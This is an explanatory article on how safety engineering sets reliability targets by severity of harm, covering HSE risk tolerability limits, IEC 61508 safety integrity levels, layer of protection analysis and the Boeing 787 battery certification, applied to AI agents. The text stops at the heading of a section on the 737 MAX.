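# Setting Reliability Targets by Severity of Harm: Safety Integrity Levels, Aircraft Certification and AI Autonomy

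## Why a failure rate means little without the harm it causes

Safety engineers decide how reliable a system must be by the harm its failure could do. They accept frequent failures that cause only a nuisance or a repair bill, but require failures that could kill people to be extremely rare. Over several decades, regulators of chemical plants, nuclear reactors and airliners have turned this principle into numerical targets. It now also applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database.

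If an agent that sorts email fails at 1 task in 100, it puts those messages in the wrong folder, and the owner of the mailbox finds them late or misses them. If an agent that adjusts drug doses on a hospital ward fails at the same rate, it gets 1 dose in 100 wrong. Many of those errors will do no harm, some will make a patient ill, and a few could kill. Both agents have a 99% success rate, so that figure gives a hospital almost no help in deciding whether to let an agent adjust doses.

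### Severity, risk and units

Severity is how bad the effect of a failure is, whatever its probability. Risk combines the probability of a harmful event with its severity. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), written for the general public by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), points out that everyday speech blurs severity and risk. Someone who watches a steeplechaser ride at a high fence and calls it risky may mean that hitting the fence would have nasty consequences, not that the horse will probably hit it.

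An appendix to the same document defines risk more strictly, as the probability of a particular undesirable event, either within a stated period or as the result of a stated situation. A rate without a unit is therefore incomplete, and similar-looking rates can mean very different things. HSE gave the risk of death from surgical anaesthesia as 1 in 25,000 per operation, on British figures from the early 1970s, and the risk of death from solo rock climbing as 1 in 25,000 per hour. A patient typically faces the first risk a few times in a lifetime. A climber who goes out for five hours every weekend climbs for 260 hours a year, which gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 100.

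Rates in different units can also be combined, as long as the units are tracked. In a simplified reactor accident that HSE worked through, the main pumps that feed water to the boilers fail about once in 100 years, which is a rate per year. The shutdown system should then stop the reactor, but it fails about once in 100,000 demands. A rate per demand suits a safeguard that sits idle until it is needed. Multiplying the two rates gives about one such accident in 10 million years. The multiplication is valid only if whatever stopped the pumps does not affect the shutdown system.

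An AI agent's failure rate is most naturally measured per task, but a hospital needs to know the risk to a patient over a year. To calculate that risk from the failure rate, it must know how many tasks affect each patient in a year and how often a failed task causes harm.

### Random, systematic and common-cause failures

A random failure comes from chance physical causes such as wear. Pumps and valves fail this way, and because industry has run thousands of them, engineers can estimate the rate from records. They can also achieve a lower rate by fitting a spare, which they call redundancy. If each of two pumps fails to start once in 100 demands, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 demands.

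Systematic failures come from a mistake in specification, design or training, and they recur whenever their trigger recurs. A second copy of a badly designed pump has the same flaw, so adding one doesn't protect against it. HSE described the usual remedy, which is to have separate teams design dissimilar components for the same job. It also noted that in software experiments, designers who worked independently on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes.

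A common-cause failure disables several supposedly independent safeguards for the same reason. In the reactor example, an inspector might insist on two emergency pumps and then notice that both run off the same electrical supply. If that supply is dead on 1 demand in 1,000, the pair fails about once in 900 demands instead of once in 10,000, and better pumps would hardly change that. Driving one pump by electricity and the other by steam removes this shared weakness.

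An AI agent's mistakes are mostly systematic, because it does not wear out. An agent that confuses milligrams with micrograms on one hospital's charts will tend to do so on any chart with the same layout. Many AI models choose their output partly at random, so the error may appear on one run and not the next, but the underlying weakness comes from training. The figure of 1 failure in 100 therefore applies only to the mix of tasks on which it was measured. On a ward with different charts, the rate may be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. If the hospital uses a second copy of the same model to check each dose, the checker may well make the same mistake, and multiplying the two error rates would then badly understate the danger.

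### Which risks a regulator tolerates

Once a risk is estimated, someone must decide whether it is low enough. British practice grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate. HSE responded with the nuclear document, and *Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001) extended the approach to industrial hazards in general.

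Both rest on a distinction between tolerating a risk and accepting it. To accept a risk is to take it pretty well as it is. Tolerable risk is the level that a regulator or operator puts up with in return for a benefit, provided that those in charge keep it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE divides risks into three regions:

- In the unacceptable region, HSE rules an activity out whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or exceptional reasons apply.
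- In the tolerable region, the activity may go on if the operator has assessed the risk properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it from time to time.
- In the broadly acceptable region, people generally regard the risk as insignificant, and HSE does not usually ask for more.

HSE set numerical boundaries only for the risk of death. For a worker, the risk becomes unacceptable at about 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, which only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots exceeded. For a member of the public on whom others impose a risk, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE judged that the public, who have less choice in the matter, should face a risk at least ten times lower than workers, and this limit happened to match the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident.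 For both groups, a risk of 1 in a million a year marks the top of the broadly acceptable region. HSE explained that this was roughly the risk of electrocution at home, which does not change how people behave.

These boundaries are guidelines that rarely decide a case in practice. The yearly death rate in British construction in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. Most of the pressure on operators comes from the duty to keep reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since-withdrawn advice to inspectors of major chemical sites, valued preventing one expected death at about £1.65 million in 2008. A measure with a 1 in 100 chance of saving one life would then be worth £16,500. Near the broadly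 acceptable boundary, an operator might have to spend little more than that. Near the intolerable boundary, the operator would have to spend up to £165,000 if the multiplier were 10, which HSE mentioned as a possible ceiling. HSE admitted that it was unclear how the multiplier should grow between the two boundaries.

The limits can be applied to the dosing agent using invented numbers. If the agent changes a patient's dose once a week, gets 1 change in 100 wrong, and 1 wrong dose in 1,000 is fatal, the patient's yearly risk of death from an error is 52 × 1/100 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 1,900. That is about five times the public limit of 1 in 10,000. To meet the limit, the agent could get no more than 1 change in 520 wrong. With a more dangerous drug, where 1 wrong dose in 10 is fatal, it could get no more than 1 in 52,000 wrong. These figures are only illustrative, because HSE set its limits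 for industrial hazards, and a patient who benefits from the treatment might reasonably accept more risk. But if an error is ten times as likely to kill, the tolerable error rate is ten times lower. A program that files email would not need an error rate as low as 1 in 52,000 under any similar calculation.

The framework is still in use, but people disagree about who should set the numbers. HSE (2025) is moving it to web pages and does not intend to change its principles, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) keeps it central to its own decisions. A government taskforce under John Fingleton argued in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that the government, not individual regulators, should define the national standard for tolerable risk, as part of a remedy for what it saw as an overly conservative culture. The think tank Policy Exchange says in *Fingleton Review Comment* (2025)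 that the Prime Minister accepted all the taskforce's recommendations.

### When one failure can kill many people

The yearly limits apply to each person separately, regardless of how many people share a danger. HSE gave the example of a supermarket near a chemical plant. Each shopper spends so little time there that the risk to any one of them is tiny, but the shop is full all day, so one bad release of gas would kill many people. Regulators call the risk to the whole group societal risk, which relates the frequency of an accident to the number of people it would kill.

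Practitioners often confuse individual risk with societal risk. The limit for an individual stays the same however many others are exposed. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, described errors they had met as consultants to hazardous industries. These included the mistaken belief that if a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 is tolerable for one person, then ten people exposed together may each bear only 1 in a million. The number of people matters for societal risk, where an accident that harms 100 people counts 100 times as much as an equally likely accident that harms one.

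HSE has published one criterion for societal risk. It treats the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident there that kills 50 or more people has an estimated frequency above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE derived this from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged just tolerable after improvements, and warned that it might not suit other dangers, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. In the 1992 revision of the nuclear document, HSE described a study of dangerous cargoes that started from the same Canvey assessment and used the same frequency, but for accidents killing 500 people. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the later, 50-death criterion is ten times stricter.

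Extending a single point to other death tolls requires a rule for weighting severity. Under proportional weighting, an accident that would kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. This gives a line with a slope of −1 on a graph of frequency against deaths with logarithmic scales, and both the cargo study and HSE's advice to chemical inspectors used that slope. If ten deaths count more than ten times as much as one, the line is steeper. The table extends HSE's point under both rules. Its steeper rule, which weights severity by the square of the number of deaths, is an illustration and not an HSE criterion.

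| Deaths in one accident | Highest tolerable frequency, proportional | Highest tolerable frequency, deaths squared |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 5,000 years |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 20,000 years |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 years | 1 in 500,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 2,000,000 years |

Every row in the proportional column allows the same average loss, one death per 100 years. The main argument for this approach is that a life counts the same whether a person dies alone or in a crowd. An operator who spends money to cut the chance of a 500-death accident from 1 in 50,000 a year to 1 in 500,000 saves about one life per 110 years on average, and might have saved more by spending it on preventing smaller, more common accidents.

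The case for a steeper line starts from how people respond to disasters. HSE observed that a single event with many deaths disturbs the public more than the same number of deaths in separate events, partly because a disaster also brings disruption, ruined land and questions about who was responsible. A regulator can count these losses separately, and one that also gives each death more weight risks counting them twice. In its advice on chemical sites, HSE noted that research had questioned explicit aversion to large accidents, and it favoured using expected deaths, which are the frequency of an accident multiplied by the number of people it kills.

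A reliability target has to account for the size of the largest possible accident, which for AI agents depends on how many copies are running. If 200 hospitals use the same model and an update introduces a fault in how it reads charts, errors that would otherwise have been spread over years can happen in the same week.

### The question for AI

Discussions of what AI agents can safely do alone mostly use two measures, autonomy levels and success thresholds. An autonomy level ranks how much a system does without human approval or supervision. A success threshold is the success rate, often 50% or 80%, at which evaluators credit a system with being able to do a task. Neither depends on how much harm a failure would cause, so an agent that files email unsupervised and one that changes medication doses unsupervised can have the same autonomy level and pass the same threshold.

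Older industries set stricter targets for failures that cause more harm. Process plants sort safety functions, the actions that must happen to prevent a specific accident, into four bands of increasing strictness. Airliner certification applies a limit of about one in a billion per flight hour only to failures that would destroy the aircraft. If the thresholds for AI autonomy should also rise with the harm a failed task can cause, someone has to choose the numbers, including for harms such as lost data or stolen money that HSE's limits on deaths do not cover, and someone has to find a way to show that an agent meets them.

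## Safety integrity levels in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants rely on automatic equipment that acts when a process gets out of control. For example, a sensor reads the pressure in a vessel, and a controller compares the reading with a limit and shuts the valve that feeds the vessel if the pressure is too high. Closing that valve in time is a safety function, and someone has to decide how often it may fail.

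The usual method comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical and electronic equipment. Between 1998 and 2000, the IEC published IEC 61508, a standard for safety functions in any industry. IEC 61511, published in 2003, adapts the method to refineries, chemical works, paper mills and similar plants, but not to nuclear reactors. Under both standards, engineers sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to how rarely each may fail dangerously.

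IEC does not prescribe a SIL for any particular hazard, or a method for choosing one. According to its *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition of IEC 61508's first part, the choice requires detailed knowledge of the industry concerned. IEC was mainly concerned with harm to people and the environment, but it lets companies use the same levels for equipment that protects only property.

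The harm enters through a tolerable frequency, which is lower for worse accidents. Dividing it by the frequency the accident would have without the safety function gives the highest probability of failure on demand (PFD) that the function may have:

required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ frequency without the safety function

If an accident would happen once in 10 years without the safety function and the company tolerates it once in 1,000 years, the function may fail at most once in every 100 demands.

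### What the four levels measure

Each SIL covers a tenfold range. IEC defines the ranges in two ways, one for functions that rarely have to act and one for functions that act often or all the time.

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | The hourly range as average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
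| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, not to a single piece of equipment. Suppose a function that responds to rising pressure relies on a sensor that fails 5 times in 10,000 demands, a controller that fails once and a valve that fails 14 times. Any one of these failures defeats the function, so the probabilities add up to 20 in 10,000, a PFD of 0.002, which is in the SIL 2 range. What salespeople call a "SIL 3 valve" can only be a valve that is good enough to form part of a SIL 3 function. Companies can apply IEC's requirements to a single component, but IEC notes in the 2025 draft that this does not give the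 component a final SIL of its own. One controller may also serve a dozen functions with different SILs.

Only dangerous failures count toward the SIL. The feed valve sticking open counts because the vessel can burst, but the valve closing for no reason does not, because the plant only loses an hour's production. Whether a failure is dangerous depends on the function. A dead airbag controller is dangerous for the function of inflating the bag in a crash, but harmless for the function of not inflating it in normal driving.

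*Using Safety Application Notes to Aid Safety Designs* (Borres, 2026) shows how engineers sort these failures for a single chip, a voltage regulator that powers the controller of a safety function. Borres works for the chip maker Analog Devices. The regulator has a predicted failure rate of 7.15 per billion hours. In 29% of failures the output drops to zero, which shuts the controller down and puts the function in its safe state. Another 25% have no effect on the function. The remaining 46% are dangerous because they can disable the function, in most cases because the voltage rises and damages the controller. Borres assumes a protective circuit that detects 60% of the high-voltage failures and cuts the power. That leaves about 1.7 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours, less than a quarter of the chip's failures.

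### Failures per demand and failures per hour

A function that rarely has to act can fail without anyone noticing. A valve that has rusted open looks the same as a working one until someone tries to close it. Plants therefore carry out proof tests, in which a technician operates the function on purpose to reveal hidden faults. If dangerous failures happen at a steady rate λ and the interval between tests is T, a failure occurs on average halfway through the interval and stays hidden for the other half. The average probability that the function has already failed when a demand comes is then roughly

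PFD ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

A valve that fails dangerously once in 50 years has a λ of 0.02 a year. With a yearly test, its PFD is 0.01, on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Testing every three months lowers the PFD to 0.0025, while testing every five years raises it to about 0.05. The same valve can therefore serve a SIL 2 function in one plant but only a SIL 1 function in another, depending on how often each plant tests it.

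The probability that the valve has failed rises between tests, from close to zero just after one test to 0.02, twice the average, just before the next yearly test. In a draft of Part 5 of IEC 61508, the guidance on choosing SILs, IEC (2025) suggests that where tests are far apart a company might also cap the probability just before a test, or require the function to stay within its SIL for, say, 90% of the time.

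A probability per demand gives absurd results for functions that act often. A function that fails dangerously once in ten years and is tested yearly has a PFD of 0.05. If it had to act every month, multiplying 12 demands by 0.05 would predict 0.6 accidents a year, six times the number of failures that could cause them. In practice, the first demand after a failure produces the accident, which reveals the fault. Proof tests hardly help, because the next demand usually arrives before the next test, so the accident rate is close to the failure rate. IEC sets the boundary at one demand a year, and functions that act more often, or continuously, have to meet the hourly limits.

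The two scales nearly agree at the dividing line of one demand a year. At that rate, a function that fails on 1 demand in 10 allows 0.1 accidents a year. The corresponding hourly limit, 1 failure in 100,000 hours, works out at 0.088 a year.

### Layer of protection analysis

Large chemical plants mostly choose SILs by layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The engineer starts from one accident and one cause, estimates how often the cause arises, and multiplies that frequency by the failure probability of each existing safeguard. The safety function must then reduce the result to the tolerable frequency.

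The company chooses the tolerable frequency, within any limits a regulator sets. HSE's limits for workers and the public cover all the risks a person faces from the activity, so a single accident can account for only part of them. In the Part 5 draft, IEC suggests giving each safety function a percentage of the total. If a company wants to keep the yearly risk of death for its most exposed worker below 1 in 10,000, and that worker faces ten possible accidents of similar size, each can be allowed to happen about once in 100,000 years.

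Many companies set a stricter limit on the frequency of accidents that kill several people. In the example below, that limit is 1 in a million a year, ten times stricter than for the lesser accident. The limit tightens in proportion to the number of deaths if the larger accident would kill ten times as many people, and by more than that if it would kill fewer.

In the example, the pressure in a vessel starts to climb out of control 0.5 times a year. An alarm sounds, and the operator misses it or responds too late 1 time in 10. A relief valve, which opens under pressure and needs no electronics, fails 1 time in 100. The company wants to know how reliable an automatic shutdown of the feed must be.

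| Step | Accident with several deaths | Lesser accident |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure starts to climb | 0.5 a year | 0.5 a year |
| Operator misses the alarm (1 in 10) | 0.05 a year | 0.05 a year |
| Relief valve also fails (1 in 100) | 0.0005 a year | 0.0005 a year |
| Tolerable frequency | 0.000001 a year | 0.00001 a year |
| Required PFD of the shutdown | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| SIL | 2 | 1 |

Without the shutdown, the vessel would burst about once in 2,000 years. The shutdown has to cut this frequency by a factor of 500 if several people could die and by a factor of 50 in the lesser case.

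The company has to give the equipment supplier the required PFD of 0.002 as well as the SIL. A shutdown with a PFD of 0.009 is also a SIL 2 function, but it would fail four and a half times as often as the several-death accident allows.

Small errors in the inputs can also raise the required SIL by a level. If the pressure climbs twice a year, four times as often as the engineer assumed, the required PFD falls to 0.0005, which is SIL 3. The same happens if residue blocks the relief valve so that it fails 1 time in 10. Engineers take such figures from the plant's own records or from industry tables, which describe an average plant with well-maintained valves. Companies commonly exaggerate the protection they get from their ordinary control systems, which are not built to IEC 61511, so the standard limits the credit they can claim for them to a tenfold reduction in risk.

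An engineer may also account for the chance that nobody is nearby. If people are close to the vessel 10% of the time, the tolerable frequency of a burst is ten times higher, and the required PFD for the worse accident rises from 0.002 to 0.02. This adjustment is valid only if a burst is equally likely whether or not people are present. But pressure often gets out of control during start-up or repairs, when technicians are also next to the equipment.

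### Risk matrices and risk graphs

LOPA takes time, and a large plant may have hundreds of safety functions. Two quicker methods replace the multiplication with categories.

In a risk matrix, the engineer finds the class of a risk from the row for how often the accident would happen and the column for its severity. The matrix below has the form illustrated in IEC's guidance. Class I risks are unacceptable in any circumstances, and class IV risks are acceptable as they stand. Class II and III risks are tolerable if further reduction is not reasonably practicable, and the cost test is stricter for class II.

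| Frequency per year | Several deaths | One death | Major injuries | Minor injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | I | I | I | II |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | I | I | II | III |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | I | II | III | III |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | II | III | III | IV |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | III | III | IV | IV |
| Below 1 in 10 million | IV | IV | IV | IV |

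Without its shutdown, the vessel in the example bursts 0.0005 times a year, which puts it in the second row and, for several deaths, in class I. To reach class III, its frequency has to fall to the fifth row, below 1 in a million a year. An engineer who knows only the row has to assume its highest frequency, 1 in 1,000 a year, and so needs to cut the frequency by a factor of at least 1,000. That is the limit of SIL 2, so a careful engineer would specify SIL 3. For one death, the same reasoning gives a factor of at least 100 and, in practice, SIL 2. Both levels are one higher than LOPA gave, because the engineer has to start from 0.001 instead of 0.0005.

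A risk graph is a decision tree in which the engineer answers four questions: how bad the consequence would be, how often people are in the danger zone, whether they could get out of the way, and how often the accident would happen without the safety function. The answers lead to a SIL or, at the extremes, to the conclusion that no special safety function is necessary or that a single one is not enough. In a typical graph, the SIL is one level lower for a place where people seldom go than for one where they work all day, and one level lower again if the hazard is a slow leak that gives them time to escape.

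The graph only protects people if someone has calibrated it, which means checking that the words on the branches correspond to real frequencies and that every path leads to a tolerable risk. In the Part 5 draft, IEC recommends setting the category boundaries strictly enough that a case at the worst end of every category still meets the target. IEC admits that this is very conservative, since hardly any real case is at the worst end of every category. If three of the categories each span a factor of ten, a case in the middle of all three is about 30 times less risky than the graph assumes, and the company ends up with a function one or two levels stricter than it needs.

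This caution costs money, so a company may prefer to screen its functions with a matrix or a graph and then use LOPA for those that come out at a high level. A badly calibrated graph is worse, because it can set the required level too low in every plant that copies it.

### When the safeguards share a sensor

The multiplication in LOPA assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the vessel's designer saves money by using one pressure sensor for both the alarm and the automatic shutdown. This is the sensor described earlier, which has failed on 5 of every 10,000 occasions when the pressure rises. If it is stuck at a normal reading, the alarm stays silent and the feed valve stays open.

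With separate sensors, the operator and a shutdown with a PFD of 0.002 would both fail 2 times in 10,000. With a shared sensor, both fail whenever the sensor has failed, which is 5 times in 10,000. They also both fail when the sensor works but the operator misses the alarm and either the controller or the valve has failed, which adds 1.5 in 10,000 and brings the total to 6.5. The several-death accident becomes more than three times as frequent as the company tolerates, although the shutdown still meets its SIL 2 target and would pass every test.

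The effect is far worse if the ordinary control system reads the same sensor. A control system that receives a falsely low reading will keep raising the pressure, so the fault that disables the alarm and the shutdown also starts the accident. Suppose that 1 in 10 of the pressure rises, or 0.05 a year, begins this way. Only the relief valve can then prevent a burst, and the vessel bursts 0.0005 times a year from this cause alone, 500 times the tolerable frequency. A faster controller or a better feed valve would not help, because the fault is in the sensor.

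The simplest remedy is to give each safeguard its own sensor. If that is impossible, the engineer gives the alarm no credit, and the required PFD of the shutdown falls from 0.002 to 0.0002, which is SIL 3. The control system still needs a separate sensor.

Separate sensors of the same make can also fail together, for example because the same sludge clogs both or the same technician calibrates both wrongly. Engineers often estimate this with a beta factor, the share of one sensor's failures that would also affect the other. Suppose two sensors each have a PFD of 0.01 and either can trigger the shutdown. If they failed independently, both would fail 1 time in 10,000. With a beta factor of 5%, shared faults alone disable the pair 5 times in 10,000, and the total is about 6 in 10,000. A third identical sensor would prevent almost none of the shared failures, but a sensor that works on a different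 principle might prevent most of them. The IEC (2026) entry for the hardware part of the next edition includes new requirements on common-cause failures.

### Limits that apply besides the number

To claim a SIL, a design must meet IEC's restrictions on how equipment is arranged as well as have a low enough calculated PFD. The calculation depends on failure data, and without these restrictions a designer with optimistic data could claim SIL 3 for a single cheap sensor.

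IEC 61508 offers two ways to satisfy them. Under Route 1H, the designer calculates the safe failure fraction, which is the share of failures that either put the function in its safe state or are detected by a diagnostic. The calculation excludes failures with no effect on the function. For Borres's regulator the fraction is about 68%. When complex electronics have a fraction between 60% and 90%, the 2010 edition allows no more than SIL 1 for a single channel. One spare channel raises the limit to SIL 2, and two raise it to SIL 3.

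A designer can raise a device's safe failure fraction without making the device any less dangerous, by adding parts that cause false shutdowns. If a device has 2 undetected dangerous failures for every 3 safe ones, its fraction is 60%. Adding a part that causes 15 more false shutdowns raises the fraction to 90%, and the designer might then claim a higher SIL. IEC partly addressed this in 2010. According to O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, a summary of that year's changes, the revised wording stressed that only failures which force the safe state count as safe. False shutdowns still meet that definition, so some of the incentive remains.

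The 2010 edition also introduced the alternative, Route 2H, which drops the safe failure fraction. The designer instead needs a minimum number of spare channels and adequate failure-rate data from equipment in use. IEC 61511 takes a similar approach for process plants. IEC (2026) still lists the 2016 text of its first part, with a 2017 amendment, as current. That part requires at least one spare channel for a SIL 3 function and two for SIL 4, while a low-demand function at SIL 1 or SIL 2 needs none.

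Spare channels do not protect against systematic failures. IEC sets no numerical target for these failures because their probability cannot in general be quantified, according to the draft of the hardware part (IEC, 2025). Instead, it asks designers to follow methods of specification, review and testing that become more demanding as the SIL rises. Each component has a rating for its protection against systematic failures, called its systematic capability, and the SIL claimed for a function cannot exceed the lowest rating among its components. IEC allows a designer who has met all the requirements to claim that the function achieves its target failure rate.

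That permission is a convention. A team can follow every method listed for SIL 3 and still make a mistake that causes the safety function to fail on every demand. The convention has drawn the most criticism when applied to software, which fails only systematically.

A function is therefore rated separately on its calculated failure probability, the arrangement of its hardware and its systematic capability, and its overall SIL can be no higher than the lowest of the three. A shutdown with a PFD of 0.0005 would reach SIL 3 on the calculation, but only SIL 1 overall if it depended on a single channel of complex electronics with a safe failure fraction of 68%.

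### When SIL 4 is not enough

IEC does not let a company claim a PFD below 1 in 100,000 for a single safety system or, if the system is in continuous use, fewer than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. In the 2025 drafts, IEC explains that simple systems might do better, but that these limits reflect what is currently achievable for relatively complex ones, such as programmable electronics.

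Suppose the vessel had no safeguard other than the shutdown, because its contents were too toxic to vent through a relief valve and the pressure climbed too fast for an operator to react. Without the shutdown, the accident would happen 0.5 times a year. Reducing that to 1 in a million a year would take a PFD of 0.000002, a fifth of the lowest value anyone may claim for a single system.

Two separate shutdown systems with PFDs of 0.001 and 0.002 meet the target of 0.000002 only if they fail independently. If even 1% of the first system's failures also disable the second, the pair fails together 1 time in 100,000, which is five times too often. That 1% could come from a shared power supply, maintenance contractor or misunderstanding of how the process behaves.

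When the risk must be reduced by a factor of more than 10,000, IEC 61511 instead requires the company to reconsider the design and the other layers of protection to see whether it can lower the requirement. The company could fit a vessel strong enough to hold the highest pressure the feed pump can produce, in which case the shutdown may not need a SIL at all. It could also keep less of the toxic material on site, move the control room farther away, or vent the vessel into a scrubber that neutralises the gas. Such changes lower the frequency or severity of the accident, and a company can often demonstrate their effect more easily than it could demonstrate a rate of one failure in 500,000 demands.

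The scheme also has a lower limit. IEC 61508 does not apply to a function that is allowed to fail more than 1 time in 10, provided that the function is enough on its own to meet the tolerable risk. Such a function may still be useful.

### The third edition

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 remains in force because IEC has not yet issued a third. National committees voted on a draft between February and May 2025, and IEC registered the final text of the software part on 1 June 2026. IEC (2026) lists the first part as in development, with the final vote closing on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association, a cross-industry group that helps companies apply the standard, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

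The new edition keeps the four levels and the floor beneath them. It distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function needs and the systematic capability its components have achieved, and sets out how independent the people who check a safety function must be from its designers.

The 2025 draft of the IEC standard also covers artificial intelligence for the first time, sorting software into three technology classes. Developers can build and check class I software with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but developers can identify additional methods that fill the gap. Nobody can yet identify adequate methods for class III, which would probably include a large language model acting as an agent today. The draft applies the standard to class I as it stands and to class II only together with a separate specification for AI, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It makes no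 such provision for class III. However, IEC allows a SIL for hardware that runs software of any class, so a plant could run a large language model on hardware that meets SIL 3 and still be unable to claim a SIL for the model's decisions.

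## Two Boeing aircraft whose safety assessments were wrong

To certify an airliner, its manufacturer has to identify its failure conditions, which are the effects that one or more failures could have on the aircraft and the people in it. The manufacturer then judges how severe each condition would be and estimates how often it would occur. The severity determines the maximum rate. A catastrophic condition, which would kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft, may occur only about once in a billion flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a hazardous condition, which could seriously injure or kill a few people on board, and once in 100,000 hours for a less severe one, classed as major. A catastrophic condition must also never result from a single failure. Boeing badly underestimated how often the 787's batteries would fail. On the 737 MAX, it assigned too low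 a severity class to an automatic flight control function activating when it shouldn't. Nobody died in the battery failures, but two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

### The 787 battery

On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at a gate in Boston. A mechanic found flames at the battery of the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies power when the main engines are off. Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways 787 made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan after its main battery, the same model as the one in Boston, failed in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, grounded the 787s in the US, and authorities elsewhere did the same.

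Each battery contained eight lithium-ion cells. A short circuit inside a cell can make it heat uncontrollably, a process called thermal runaway, until it vents smoke and flammable liquid. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing had estimated that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when venting occurred for the second time.

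If Boeing's estimate had been right, the expected number of events in 52,000 hours would have been 0.0052. For rare, independent events, the chance of two or more is close to half the square of the expected number:

P(two or more) ≈ 0.0052² ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0000135

That is about 1 in 74,000. If the estimate applied to each of the two batteries on an aircraft, the expected number of failures would double and the chance would be about 1 in 19,000. A shared cause, such as a bad production batch, would make a pair of failures more likely, but in that case Boeing's estimate was wrong because it left that cause out. Bad luck is also an unlikely explanation, because even across a hundred independent estimates of this kind, the chance that any would miss by so much is only about 1 in 740.

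The observed rate was 1 in 26,000 hours, 385 times the estimate. Two events are too few to determine the true rate precisely, but even the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, about 1 in 215,000 hours, is 47 times the estimate.

### Where the estimate came from

The battery's Japanese manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had no service records for the new cells, so it used those of about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed. After N hours without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ N per hour. If each of the 14,000 cells had run for two years, they would have logged about 245 million hours in total, equivalent to 31 million hours for eight-cell batteries. That would support a battery failure rate below about 1 in 10 million hours.

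Even if there was enough data, it came from industrial cells, which do not go through the changes in altitude that an aircraft battery does and may charge and discharge in a different pattern. The NTSB accepted that GS Yuasa's method was normal practice for parts that work under similar stresses, but found no documented comparison of the stresses in the two uses. At the factory, its investigators saw that welding produced debris and that inspectors could not reliably detect debris or wrinkles inside a finished cell, either of which could cause a short circuit.

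### The assumption that one cell would fail alone

Boeing classed a battery fire as catastrophic and smoke without fire as hazardous. It concluded that only overcharging could start a fire, and designed the protection against overcharging to fail less than once in a billion flight hours. It expected an internal short circuit to cause smoke but not fire, because it believed that one overheating cell would not make neighbouring cells overheat.

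In Boston, all eight cells went into thermal runaway, so the limit of 1 in a billion per hour should have applied to an internal short circuit. A correct estimate of how often cells vent would not have placed it under that limit. One fire in 52,000 hours is about 19,000 times the limit.

Boeing based its belief mainly on a test from November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a prototype battery. That cell vented smoke, but the cells next to it only warmed up. After the incidents, investigators in the US and Japan repeated the test under other conditions, including with the battery case grounded, as it was on the aircraft.

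| Nail test | Case grounded | Temperature | Thermal runaway spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | 10–15 °C | No |
| Japanese investigators | No | 30 °C | No |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 30 °C | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 70 °C | Yes |
| US investigators | No | 70 °C | Yes |

Thermal runaway spread in every test with a grounded case or at the battery's maximum operating temperature of 70 °C. GS Yuasa had tested neither condition, and the vents on its prototype were arranged differently from those in the final design. Boeing and its suppliers said they had run other nail tests, but could not document them. During a test in 2009, engineers accidentally charged a battery too fast and one cell vented without affecting the rest, but the test was not designed to find out whether runaway would spread.

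A single test would have been weak evidence even under the right conditions. If thermal runaway in one cell spread to the others 95% of the time, 1 test in 20 would still show no spread.

### The 737 MAX's automatic nose-down function

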